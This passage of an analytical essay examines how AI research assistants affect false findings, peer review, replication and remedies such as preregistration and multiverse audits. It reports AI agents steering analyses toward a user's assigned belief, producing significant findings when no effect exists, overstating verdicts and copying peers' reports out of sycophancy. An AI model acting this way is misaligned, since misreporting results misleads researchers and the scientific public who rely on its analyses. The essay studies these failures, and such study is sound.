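The critical value rises slowly but without limit as γ approaches 1. A critical value of 3.98 may seem a modest requirement for stopping a search that is 172 times faster.

In AI-assisted research, a high threshold would block more true findings than it does in the model. The researcher in the model collects new data in every round, so a long search finds many real effects even when the threshold is high, whereas an agent mostly reanalyses one dataset. McCloskey and Michaillat show that their critical values still keep the error rate at or below 5% when the tests are positively correlated, as repeated analyses of the same data usually are. But a study with 35% power at the usual threshold has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 3.98 in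 a single test, and analysing the same data again adds little to that chance. The threshold would keep out false findings along with most of the true findings from small studies.

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid guessing γ by using a correction that replays the agent's own selection process. In simulations, it brings the false-positive rate back to nearly 5%. It requires an agent that selects in a stable way, and it can't account for a researcher who tries several agents and reports only one.

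### What AI reviewers can take over

Journals can use cheap AI just as authors can. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, divide a journal's work into two services. Technical validation checks whether a paper meets a stated standard, such as having code that runs and numbers that reproduce, and AI can increasingly do this at scale. Endorsement is a judgement that the work is original and significant, and it requires scarce expert attention. In their account, a journal differs from an automated platform because accountable people make this judgement, using criteria that their research community controls. They don't assume that people judge significance better than AI does.

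Weak submissions also come in two streams. Validation can catch flawed papers, which contain fabricated or erroneous results, but valid papers with little to say will pass. Which kind of AI helps reviewers more depends on the mix. If a journal receives 300 trivial papers and 100 flawed ones, a tool that sorts papers by significance is worth roughly three times as much at the margin as one that checks validity. (The full result also adjusts for how far each tool deters submissions and how often reviewers endorse each kind of paper by mistake.)

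Steered findings don't clearly belong to either stream. Their code runs and their numbers reproduce, so validation will usually pass them, as the AI reviewer passed most of the analyses by Miao and colleagues' agents. Unlike a trivial paper, a steered one may also appear to have an important result. AI validation could therefore save referees a lot of work without removing many of these false findings.

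Reviewers who see only the text may not do much better. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. The agents also founded a journal, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of the 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the same 16 after correction. At those rates, a flag raises the odds of a flaw by only a tenth.

Authors can also run the journal's tools before they submit. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models an AI screen that reads a mark based on rule-based checks. In the model, authors can fix the mark without improving the paper, and once this is easy enough, the screen certifies every paper it reads. This is already a practical concern because Refine, an AI referee built by economists, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers in August 2026. If publishers use such a tool only to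 audit papers they have already accepted, it can't affect which papers they choose.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts AI checks for problems such as invented references or results that don't reproduce, but objects to using robustness or preregistration as a test of whether research is good. Gao and Xiao found one paper whose robustness check didn't test the version of the problem that threatened its conclusion. They recommend letting authors contest AI-generated robustness evidence rather than treating it as an automatic verdict.

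### When a journal's endorsement stays credible

In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. A journal encourages more substantive work than a platform that only validates papers if the weight the journal's reviewers give presentation, relative to substance, is below a threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the threshold is κ/ρ, where κ measures how difficult presentation is and ρ measures how strongly presentation and substance compete for an author's time. If AI halves κ and leaves ρ unchanged, the threshold halves. A journal whose reviewers are mildly impressed by good writing could then encourage less substantive work than the platform, even if the reviewers' behaviour hasn't changed. But if AI makes presentation almost effortless, ρ falls too and the problem shrinks. An assistant's overstated verdict seems close to presentation,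 because it makes a paper more impressive without changing what the data support.

Editors may also lose a way of telling strong researchers from weak ones. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes an editor who offers closer review to authors who submit papers of wider scope. This separates the two groups only if weaker researchers find that the closer review isn't worth the extra work of drafting, so it fails when drafting becomes easy.

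In Bichler and Gopal's model, the credibility of an endorsement is the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. Suppose a journal endorses 80 genuine papers and 20 worthless ones, so its credibility is 80%. If the number of worthless papers doubles, credibility falls to 67%. Acceptance then helps a good researcher's career less, and if a quarter of the genuine authors leave, credibility falls to 60%, which gives others a reason to leave. Credibility can settle at a lower, stable level if the number of worthless papers stays below a threshold. Past that threshold, no stable level is possible with genuine authors still taking part, and their participation collapses suddenly.

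Submissions have grown quickly at some journals. Bichler and Gopal cite a rise of about 42% at *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT. They advise editors to track how many worthless papers they accept and how many genuine authors still submit, because the average quality of published papers can rise while the total amount of substantive work falls.

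## Following errors through a literature

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that a false finding does damage when a field accepts it and builds on it, as with mistaken claims about the role of stress in causing ulcers. One that nobody uses does little harm. Journals are therefore only the first filter, and later studies may expose a false finding or repeat it.

### How a field comes to accept a claim

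*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models this process as a series of tests of one claim. The tests are usually different experiments rather than exact repeats. After each published result, readers update the probability that the claim is true. If the probability rises above a high threshold, such as 99.9%, the field accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it. If it falls below a low threshold, such as 0.1%, the field rejects the claim. Readers know the tests' nominal error rates but don't allow for unpublished null results.

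A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1−β)/α, and a null result multiplies them by β/(1−α). In the strong field (power of 0.80 and α = 0.05), these factors are 16 and 0.21, so the natural log of the odds rises by 2.77 or falls by 1.56. The table shows one possible sequence of results, starting from even odds.

| Published result | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
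|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 50% |
| Positive | 16 | 94% |
| Null | 3.4 | 77% |
| Positive | 54 | 98.2% |
| Positive | 862 | 99.88% |
| Positive | 13,797 | 99.99% (accepted) |

If the claim is false, researchers need 80 tests on average to get four positive results. Readers who see only those four and one null result would have missed about 75 other null results.

Hiding null results didn't change the share of false findings, but it can change which claims readers accept, because they weigh positive results against null ones. Nissen and colleagues found that false claims usually become accepted as fact when null results are published too rarely. With power of 0.60 and α = 0.05, null results have to be at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones to prevent this. True claims are almost always accepted either way.

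Steering makes the problem worse. The next table illustrates this by following a false claim in the strong field, starting from even odds and using the same thresholds. In the last column, the false-positive rate is 12%, from the calculation with a = 0.8, s = 0.5 and m = 5, but readers still assume it is 5%. The first two publication rates are van Zwet and colleagues' estimates for claims in SCORE papers and for cognitive neuroscience.

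| Chance that a null result appears, relative to a positive one | False claims accepted without steering | False claims accepted with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.35 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

The same amount of steering only doubled the strong field's share of false findings, from 6% to 12%. Steering can have a much larger effect on accepted facts because the errors accumulate from one study to the next. A publication rate as low as 0.12 for negative results is realistic in some fields. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were published as positive.

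Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. In the top row with steering, 53% of the published tests of a false claim are positive, so each new study raises belief in it on average. A stricter threshold then mostly delays the claim's acceptance.

The model probably overstates how often fields accept false claims, because its researchers keep testing a claim until they reach a verdict, while real researchers often lose interest first. Null results may also become easier to publish once a claim is widely believed, because they are then surprising. The first papers on whether symmetrical animals mate more successfully all reported strong links, and null results became more common later. When Nissen and colleagues added this pattern to the model, false claims won acceptance much less often. They also limit their conclusions to modest claims that a field settles with one or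 two dozen studies. This excludes claims like the link between smoking and cancer, which has far more evidence behind it and survived attacks by well-funded opponents.

### What replications add

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a population of researchers studying many hypotheses at once. Each researcher either tests a new hypothesis or retests a published one. Readers judge a hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of published null results.

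A replication's value as evidence depends on the same quantities as the original finding's. If a tenth of hypotheses are true, power is 0.80 and α is 0.05, most hypotheses with one successful replication are true. If only one in a thousand is true, power is 0.60, α is 0.10 and many results go unpublished, the tally has to reach five or more before a hypothesis is more likely to be true than false.

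McElreath and Smaldino also compared two flawed literatures. In the first, the original studies had a false-positive rate of 20% and careful researchers repeated them. In the second, the original studies were good but the replications had power of only 0.50. Readers needed more replications in the first case to reach the same confidence. This suggests that steering in original studies would create extra work for a field even if everyone who replicated them avoided steering.

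The two models lead to different conclusions about which null results matter. In McElreath and Smaldino's model, a failed replication is usually more informative than a successful one, but leaving out null results on new hypotheses does almost no harm because most new hypotheses are false. Nissen and colleagues found no advantage in leaving out any result. They object that a tally of positive minus null results discards information. The tally is −1 for one null result and no positive ones, and also for four null results and three positive ones. With α = 0.01 and power of 0.30, for example, the first record lowers the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 30%, while the second raises them more than 6,000-fold.

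That objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the models' shared result that published null results correct a literature when they test claims researchers already take seriously. The disagreement over first tests matters mainly for judging how useful it would be to publish every null result.

### When studies share an assistant

Both models treat each study's errors as independent. If twenty laboratories make unrelated mistakes, some overestimate an effect and others underestimate it, so the average is close to the truth. If all twenty use the same AI model and it makes the same mistake for each of them, adding more laboratories does not remove that mistake from the average.

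Bao and colleagues and Kamitani and Shirakawa both describe this with a standard formula. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, then n studies carry as much information as

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five studies are worth 2.8 independent studies, 20 are worth 4.2, and no number of them is worth more than five. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten.

A shared flaw also makes false agreement more common. Suppose an assistant's usual analysis gives a positive result 75% of the time for one in ten false claims, perhaps because it always leaves out the same control variable, and 5% of the time for the rest. The average false-positive rate is 12%, as in the steered strong field. If errors were independent, three studies of a false claim would all be positive 0.17% of the time. With the shared flaw, this happens 4.2% of the time. After three positive results,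 readers who assume independent tests at α = 0.05 will multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4,096. The correct factor is 12, which is less than the 16 they should get from one sound study.

Nobody has measured ρ for studies that use the same assistant, and the evidence from model behavior is mixed. GPT-6-Luna tended to lead its immigration briefs with the same analysis whichever side had asked for them, which would produce shared errors. The agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment disagreed with one another despite having the same prompt, which would make errors more independent.

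Sycophancy itself creates shared errors only when researchers hope for the same result. Miao and colleagues' agents leaned in opposite directions when given opposite beliefs, so a sceptic and a believer using the same assistant might reach contradictory conclusions. But most people who follow up a promising finding hope it is true, so their assistants would err in the same direction even if they ran on different models.

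Errors can also spread through the papers that assistants read. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes "ghost evidence", in which several AI systems draw on the same one-sided literature. Later systems then cite the earlier ones' outputs as independent support. Each paper can be defensible given what its system retrieved. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. An assistant that retrieved the early positive studies, but not the large replication that found little support, could propose new interventions based on the effect without inventing anything.

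Models can miss even formal corrections. Chauhan cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the problems. A current assistant that searches the web might do better than that older model.

### Which hypotheses scientists and models choose

Corrections also depend on somebody proposing that an accepted effect might not exist. The survey by Bao and colleagues shows that this is rare. They gave language models research puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, with the original hypotheses removed. The preprints' authors then rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which yielded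 25,139 sets of ratings.

On a nine-point scale, each extra point scientists gave an idea for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Senior scientists rated the quality of the models' ideas about the same as others did but were less willing to pursue them. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings, which Bao and colleagues tentatively attribute to the social sciences having more competing theories.

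If researchers choose follow-up studies this way, they will add evidence mainly to claims that already seem likely and familiar. But the scientists were only stating their intentions, and they knew the ideas came from AI.

Nearly every model proposed a null hypothesis for fewer than 0.4% of papers, less than half the human rate. The gap remained when the models saw the papers' introductions or could search the web. It also appeared in 2026 journal articles that had no preprint. People predicted no effect in about 1% of those cases, and every model did so in at most 0.35%.

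The comparison of base models with their assistant versions covered only three pairs. Two of the assistant versions proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than their base models, but the third proposed 3% more.

The shortage of null predictions from models probably has little direct effect on a literature, because people rarely predict null results either. Even if models wrote every hypothesis and never predicted a null, fewer than one paper in a hundred would lose such a prediction. Most null results come from studies in which researchers expected to find an effect, so what an assistant does when that effect fails to appear matters more.

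The survey's results on the variety of models' ideas are more encouraging. Hypotheses from models that don't reason before answering were similar to one another, but those from reasoning models varied about as much as human authors' did. Errors that come from everyone testing the same idea may therefore be less of a problem with newer models.

AI judges could narrow the choice again. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, and they favoured ideas written by AI. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 out of 9 for novelty and human ones 6.2. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it agreed with a scientist about which of two ideas was more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

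### The trend in abstracts since 2022

Between 2010 and 2025, an average of 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null statement. After ChatGPT's release, this share rose more in medicine, which overtook social science.

This trend describes abstracts. Bao and colleagues didn't identify which papers' authors had used an assistant, so they can't compare those papers with others from the same years. They did count papers with AI as a method or topic, and found more of them in medicine. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but two fields can differ in many other ways.

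AI polishing alone seems unlikely to explain the rise. When Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, the share of null statements stayed the same.

The trend also can't show which part of the process changed. Abstracts would contain fewer null statements if assistants turned null results into positive ones, if journals rejected more null results, or if researchers ran studies with higher power. The first two would help false claims gain acceptance in the model of Nissen and colleagues, while the third would make the literature more reliable. Reading the abstracts more closely wouldn't show which of these happened, because two graduate students who agreed on whether each of 100 sentences was a null statement often disagreed on whether it began as a prediction or a result.

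### A simulation with a peak at intermediate AI use

To illustrate how AI might affect a whole field, Bao and colleagues simulated researchers estimating the sizes of many effects, most of them small. For each effect, the expected squared error after n studies is

B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1−ρ)/n

where B is a bias common to all the studies, σ is the typical error of one study and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Net knowledge is one minus the average of this error across all effects.

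Raising AI use increases n, which shrinks only the last term. It also increases the common bias, the share of null results that nobody sees, and ρ. At first, the benefit of extra studies outweighs the harm. But each additional study adds less while the harm keeps growing, so net knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use. That level is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies.

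This shape follows from the assumptions. Bao and colleagues note that the best level of AI use would be full automation without the harms, and no AI without the extra studies. They didn't fit the parameters to data, so the position of the peak is not an estimate of how much AI a real field should use. An assistant that made errors less alike, for example by running every defensible analysis, could remove the peak.

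In the simulation, net knowledge under full automation is 0.56 if researchers hide null results and 0.76 if they don't. AI isn't responsible for that whole difference, because the simulation assumes that human researchers already hide 75% of null results, compared with 85% under full automation. By the simulation's formula, if the true effect is zero, hiding null results shifts the average visible estimate by 0.48σ with human researchers and 0.59σ with full automation, so most of the distortion exists without AI. The simulation measures how accurately a field estimates effects, which can't be converted into a share of false findings.

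### The stock of unsupported findings

The more often a convincing result appears when there is nothing to find, the weaker it is as evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with their own field, which reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from their brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions, meaning those that reflect the brain data, look realistic, but so do 90% of those made up by an image generator. A realistic look then multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is instead to identify the right picture among 100, and genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and made-up ones 1%, passing multiplies the odds by 90.

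The same calculation applies to data analysis. On the employment trial, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding 100% of the time when there was a real effect and 98% of the time when there wasn't, so a significant finding multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 1.02. More findings of the same kind would add almost no evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole procedure, including the choice of which result to report, on data where the effect is absent.

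They also consider how long unsupported findings remain in circulation. Little's law, a result about queues, states that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times how long each one stays. By analogy, a field's stock of unsupported evidence is

publication rate × average overstatement × average time to correction

where overstatement is the logarithm of the ratio between the evidence readers think a finding provides and the evidence it does provide.

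A simpler version counts false findings. In the earlier illustration where 80% of researchers used AI and each produced 75% more studies, the weak field's false findings rose from 45 to 183 a year. If each one takes ten years to correct, the number of uncorrected false findings eventually grows from 450 to 1,830. To keep that number at 450, the field would have to correct each one in about two and a half years.

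Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that AI increases the publication rate and the overstatement without shortening the time to correction, since corrections need independent teams and new data. The claim about correction time is the least certain part of their argument, because agents can now reanalyse a published dataset within hours. A field might therefore catch errors from one fragile choice of analysis much sooner, though errors from an unlucky sample still require new data. Some findings are never checked and stay in the stock indefinitely. The estimated time to correction, years to decades, is a rough guess, and the formula ignores any tendency for the most overstated findings to attract attention sooner.

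### Why an amplification index gives no error rate

Chauhan gives a single number for how much AI systems amplify the literature's bias towards positive results. The calculation starts with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 92% is close to the figure that *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* cites from a 2010 analysis of how many psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypothesis. The 36% is the Open Science Collaboration's replication rate, not a share of true findings.

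Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each stage of an AI system's work:

- Retrieval gets 1.4, partly because one study found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to appear in print than null ones.
- Generation gets 1.3, because models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases.
- Evaluation gets 1.2, because AI judges favour answers for reasons such as their position or length.

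The product is 2.18. Chauhan describes the multipliers as rough estimates, and lower ones give 1.52 or 1.33. Chauhan also makes clear that the index isn't a probability. Multiplying it by psychology's gap gives 1.22, and a probability can't exceed 1.

That result shows why the index can't be a literal multiplier. The gap is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. If 36% of hypotheses are true, even a literature that presented every hypothesis as a success would have a gap of only 0.64, or 1.14 times the original. The three multipliers also measure different things, and multiplying them assumes each stage adds its full effect to the one before. Chauhan suggests the biases reinforce one another, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because omitting null results during retrieval leaves fewer to ignore in later stages.

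Even well-measured multipliers of this kind wouldn't give a rate of false findings. Suppose an AI system makes every positive result in the strong field 2.18 times as likely to reach readers as a null one. Readers see a more positive literature, but 6% of its positive findings are still false, because true and false positives are equally likely to reach them. The share would rise to 12% if false positives were 2.18 times as likely as true ones to reach readers. The evidence behind the three multipliers doesn't compare true findings with false ones, so it can't show whether that happens.

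## Comparing the remedies

Remedies for steered findings act on different parts of the formula, so the formula can be used to compare them. The table starts from the weak field under heavy steering (a = 0.8, s = 0.5 and m = 5), where 66% of positive findings are false, and makes one change at a time. Counts are per 1,000 hypotheses. The last column repeats each calculation with searches ten times as deep. All figures are illustrative.

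| Change | False findings | True findings | False share | False share if m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 56 | 66% | 85% |
| Steering rate halved (s = 0.25) | 77 | 46 | 63% | 81% |
| Steered studies stop at half of their null results (q = 0.5) | 60 | 42 | 59% | 59% |
| Steering ended | 45 | 35 | 56% | 56% |
| Power of 0.80 | 108 | 88 | 55% | 80% |
| Prior of 0.25 | 90 | 141 | 39% | 66% |
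| α of 0.005, same sample sizes | 12 | 24 | 33% | 64% |

Halving the steering rate lowers the false share by only three points. It prevents about 30 false findings, but the field also loses about ten true ones that searching had found. Ending steering returns the false share to 56%, where it was before assistants arrived. The remaining false findings come from testing unlikely hypotheses with small samples, which a better assistant can't fix.

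Raising power to 0.80 lowers the share of findings that are false because the field detects more real effects, but it doesn't make false positives less likely. It also requires samples about 3.2 times as large, so with the same total number of participants, the field could test only 316 hypotheses instead of 1,000. It would then report 34 false findings and 28 true ones, half as many discoveries as before.

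Raising the prior to 0.25 seems to reduce false findings far more than ending steering does, but it is also a much bigger change. It triples the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, from 1:9 to 1:3, and so cuts the odds that a finding is false by two-thirds. Raising the prior to just 0.14 would have the same effect as ending steering. Ranking the remedies is therefore of little use without some idea of how large a change each one could achieve, and nobody has shown how to raise a whole field's prior to 0.25.

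The stricter threshold gives the lowest false share and the fewest discoveries. At the same sample size, it cuts a single test's power from 35% to 11%. It is also the easiest of these remedies to get around. If researchers respond by searching ten times as deeply, a steered study of a non-existent effect again has a 22% chance of a positive result, and the field's false share rises to 64%, close to its original level. If cheap agents were going to deepen the search anyway, the false share would be 85% without the stricter threshold, so the threshold still helps. This weakness is related to Fishman and Sekeres's proof that fuller disclosure works better than a stricter threshold.

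Accepting null results holds up better when the agent can run more tests. In that row, a steered study has a 0.5 probability after each failed test of publishing its null result instead of trying again. The false share is 59% whether the limit is five tests or 50, because few searches last long enough to reach the limit.

The ranking of the remedies also depends on the field and on whether searching adds power. In the strong field, ending steering halves the share of findings that are false, from 12% to 6%, while raising power from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers it only to 11%. If searching adds no power in the weak field, the false share starts at 76%, and the four strongest changes bring it to between 51% and 58% at the original search depth. Together, ending steering and raising power to 0.80 would leave 36% of the weak field's findings false, and raising the prior to 0.25 as well would leave 16%.

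### Less sycophantic assistants

Developers can probably reduce some kinds of steering, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer followed an assigned belief about immigration. But it still produced false findings when asked for a compelling result, so reducing s also depends on how a model handles such requests and whether users delete its warnings.

Adding a second AI to review the first may not help much. In the experiment with 150 agents and stock-market data, Gao and Xiao gave each agent written AI reviews and let it revise. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of their estimates hardly changed. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread among agents that settled on the same kind of measure fell by 80% to 99%. Much of this drop came from copying. On the question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars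 switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to sycophancy. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore poor evidence that a result is sound.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, removes the search instead of discouraging it. Pollanen shows that a plan with a single main analysis sets m to 1 and returns the false-positive rate to α, however strongly journals prefer positive results. If every steered study complied, the share of the weak field's findings that are false would fall to 56%. If only half complied, it would be 63%, the same as if the steering rate were halved. A plan that leaves three outcomes open still allows m to be as high as 3. Pollanen considers preregistration necessary but generally not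 enough, because it doesn't change the prior or the power.

It also does little about an overstated verdict unless the plan states what would count as support. Alizadeh and colleagues' agent sometimes chose a rule that was easy to meet, so someone other than the agent should check that the rule is strict enough.

Existing data pose a more serious problem for preregistration, because researchers can try out a plan before registering it. With a public dataset, a researcher can have an agent fit 100 models for $1.68, pick the best one and then register it as the plan. The registration's timestamp can't prove that the researcher hadn't already seen the result.

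Some journals go further and review a study's question and methods before there are any results. If they accept the study, they publish it whatever the outcome. In Pollanen's model this sets q to 1, so a researcher who gets a null result has no reason to keep searching. This kind of review has the same weakness when the data already exist, since an author could submit a plan that an agent has already tested on them.

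### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify texts, and then test hypotheses on the labels. They can p-hack by changing the prompt or settings until the labels support their claim. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to restore the protection that unseen data provides. The researcher finalises the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

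Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the correct figure was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

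On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 failed on the diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the first eligible model released after registration. At least 60% of hacks still failed when the researcher chose the configuration strategically. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model. In simulations with a real effect in the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did.

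The diary result is weaker evidence than 72.7% suggests, because a configuration only had to pass 53% to count as a hack. A one-sided test on 100 pairs needs 59% to reach significance, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. A configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, which is hardly better than one picked at random, since about a quarter of all usable combinations of model and configuration passed 53%. This supports the basic idea, since the protocol removes the advantage of having searched. But the protocol doesn't make the labels accurate, and four of the six models released after the preregistration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack.

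The method would do less for an agent that analyses a fixed dataset. A subgroup that looks significant by chance will look just as significant when a newer model runs the same regression. The protocol could help if the researcher registers only a prompt and leaves the choice of analysis to the next model, but Thomas and colleagues didn't test that. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and report only the one that worked, which is a problem for any preregistration without a public registry.

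### Showing every analysis

If researchers can't avoid looking at the data first, they can at least show everything they tried. A coding agent can save each model it fits, the people it excluded and its reasons, with almost no extra work. Miao and colleagues argue that AI therefore makes a search easier to audit as well as to run. They trained a program to predict, mainly from a description of the choices made in an analysis of the immigration data, whether the estimate would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, the program would correctly pick out the positive one 92% of the time. A log of such choices could therefore help a reader see when a series of reasonable choices all favour the same answer.

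Logs show only the runs the researcher hands over, so they can't reveal discarded runs unless the agent stores every log where the researcher can't delete it.

Committing in advance to a full set of analyses goes further than logging, because the researcher then has to report the unfavourable results too. The commitment has to specify which analyses will be run, since, as Thomas and colleagues point out, an author who chooses which robustness checks to run and report can still p-hack. A multiverse analysis runs many defensible analyses and reports the whole distribution of results, and an agent that didn't write the paper can choose which analyses to include.

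Miao and colleagues' m-value expresses where a published result falls in such a distribution. It takes the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as high as the published one and the share with a result at least as low, and doubles the smaller of the two:

m-value = 2 × min[P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)]

Here t is the published result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be among repeats of the same analysis on new data if there were no effect, while an m-value measures how unusual it is among other analyses of the same data. If authors picked their analyses at random from the distribution, 5% of m-values would be below 0.05.

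Miao and colleagues estimated the distribution for the immigration question from the 4,392 acceptable analyses in their agents' logs, including those of 20 agents with no assigned belief. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for every published claim about that question. Of 897 analyses by human teams with known views, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. When they rebuilt the distribution with a different agent, the two versions agreed 93% of the time on which analyses fell below 0.05.

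The m-value can miss a lot of steering. The z-values for the middle 95% of the agents' results ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an author could report a significant negative effect with a z-value of −3, or a significant positive one with a z-value of 2.5, and neither would look extreme. Including agents with strong beliefs makes this worse, because their searches widen the range that counts as normal. A wrong result will also look typical if every analysis shares the same confounder, and the best analysis may look extreme because few others resemble it. The m-value also depends on the agents and prompts used to calculate it, so a journal would have to fix those in advance and publish them.

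### What AI-run audits have found

In October and November 2026, researchers reported three audits in which AI agents reanalysed published papers on a much larger scale than individual reviewers could. One is Gao and Xiao's study of management papers, and another is their study of finance papers, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026). The third, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), examined papers based on an American cancer registry.

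| | Management | Finance | Cancer registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 324 | 20 |
| Results reproduced | All 10 main estimates | 42% of main estimates | 77% of individual claims |
| Alternatives tried | 1,755 analyses, combining several choices | 62,409 analyses, combining several choices | One choice at a time |
| Outcome | 0% to 78% of analyses supported the conclusion | 25% did on average | 9.5% of reproduced findings flagged |

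The management audit cost $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and took about three hours of agent time. An analysis supported the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.05. One agent chose the method of calculating significance before any alternative estimates existed. No analysis met this standard for two of the papers. The best-supported result was one of two outcomes in the same paper, and 78% of its analyses met the standard.

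Individual papers show why the percentage needs interpretation. In one, all 216 analyses agreed with the published direction, but the typical effect was half the published size. In another, 95% of the analyses agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were significant. The treatment in that paper varied only between areas, but the original analysis treated smaller units within each area as independent when calculating significance. Correcting this raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15. In a third paper, 47% of the analyses supported the finding, but 90 of those 91 analyses also showed an apparent effect before the treatment had happened.

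Verdicts can also depend on which AI runs the audit. When Gao and Xiao repeated the management audit with another company's model, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, support went from zero to 38% because the second model used a different significance test. For another, it went from 10% to 46% because the second model never controlled for a trend that the first had included in every analysis. The ten papers also weren't a random sample, so their average is weak evidence about the journal as a whole.

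The finance audit covered papers that use natural experiments, which are events such as rule changes that affect some firms and not others. For claims that reported an effect, an average of 25% of the alternative analyses produced the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of claims, none did. The sign alone matched more often, in 68% of estimates on average.

Some of this weakness comes from the audit itself. The agents found the original authors' data or code for only 20 papers and rebuilt nearly all the other datasets from the original sources or substitutes. They reproduced 83% of the main estimates when they had the authors' materials and 39% when they didn't. In 87% of the failures where both sample sizes were known, the agents' sample differed in size from the published one by more than 1%. For comparison, 72% of significant estimates held up in Brodeur and colleagues' reanalyses,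 which used the original authors' data and code.

Claims that the agents could reproduce are more informative. The original analysis supported these claims 81% of the time under the audit's own significance test. Support fell to 64% when one choice differed from the original and to 47% when three or more did. This pattern would appear if authors selected favourable analyses, but also if they chose good ones, because moving away from a good analysis adds noise. The papers contained no mention of 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the papers' claims.

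Low support in an audit doesn't show that an effect is absent. In the weak field, a single test of a real effect is significant only 35% of the time, so most of the analyses could miss it. Gao and Xiao also warn that if referees expect a result to pass every check, authors may report only the ones it passes.

The cancer-registry audit had more favourable results. Its agents reproduced findings, listed up to 20 analytical choices per paper and changed them one at a time. They scored any resulting change in a finding from 1 to 9 for its importance to the paper's conclusions, and flagged 55 of 579 findings for changes that scored 7 or more. Experts checked ten of the flags and decided that nine didn't show that a defensible alternative choice would change the finding in an important way. The tenth needed further review. If the other flags were similar, only about 1% of the findings would need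 a closer look, though ten checks are too few to be confident of that.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these papers are highly robust to the alternatives they tested. The audit's subject and design probably contribute to that result. Many of the findings are descriptive, such as the average age at diagnosis, and leave little room for choice. The audit also changed only one thing at a time, so it missed the effect of combining changes, which raised the false-positive rate the most in Simmons and colleagues' simulations.

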